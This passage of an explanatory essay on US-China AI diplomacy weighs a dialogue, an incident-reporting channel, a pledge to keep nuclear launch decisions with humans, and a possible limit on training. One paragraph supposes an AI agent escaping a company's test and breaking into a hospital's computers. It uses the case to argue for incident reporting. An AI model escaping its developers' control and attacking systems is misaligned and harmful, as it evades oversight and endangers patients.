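The next exchange was due by November. That month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave an American account of the talks. There were also reports of an understanding in Shenzhen about AI and military decisions. One government's account is weak evidence of what the other has accepted, especially since the two had already used different names for the same dialogue.

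These steps ask for much less than a limit on development would:

| Step | What it restricts | What the other state would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Nothing | Whether officials attend |
| Incident channel | Silence about incidents | Incidents that the other state failed to report |
| Understanding on military decisions | Some uses of AI | How commanders use AI, which is very hard to check |
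| Limit on development | The models a state may build | Chips, data centres and perhaps research |

The channel for reporting incidents is useful even if neither state slows down. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and breaks into an American hospital's computers. American officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack unless Beijing warned them quickly. A warning would reveal little about how the company built its model, so the trade-off between transparency and security is mild. But a government might stay silent if it expected blame and thought nobody would trace the agent.

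A rule on military decisions would be closer to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend, because it would regulate how AI is used rather than who may have it. For instance, both countries could promise that only people would decide to launch nuclear weapons. Each has its own reason to keep that promise, since neither wants a faulty program to start a war. They could also keep it while training more powerful models as fast as they liked.

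A shared limit on training would be a much larger step, and the American government has shown little interest in one. Four days after announcing the dialogue, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). If he or a successor changed course, the talks would give the two governments a place to negotiate. They would still need a way to check each other's data centres, and much of the technology for doing that without exposing secrets doesn't exist yet.
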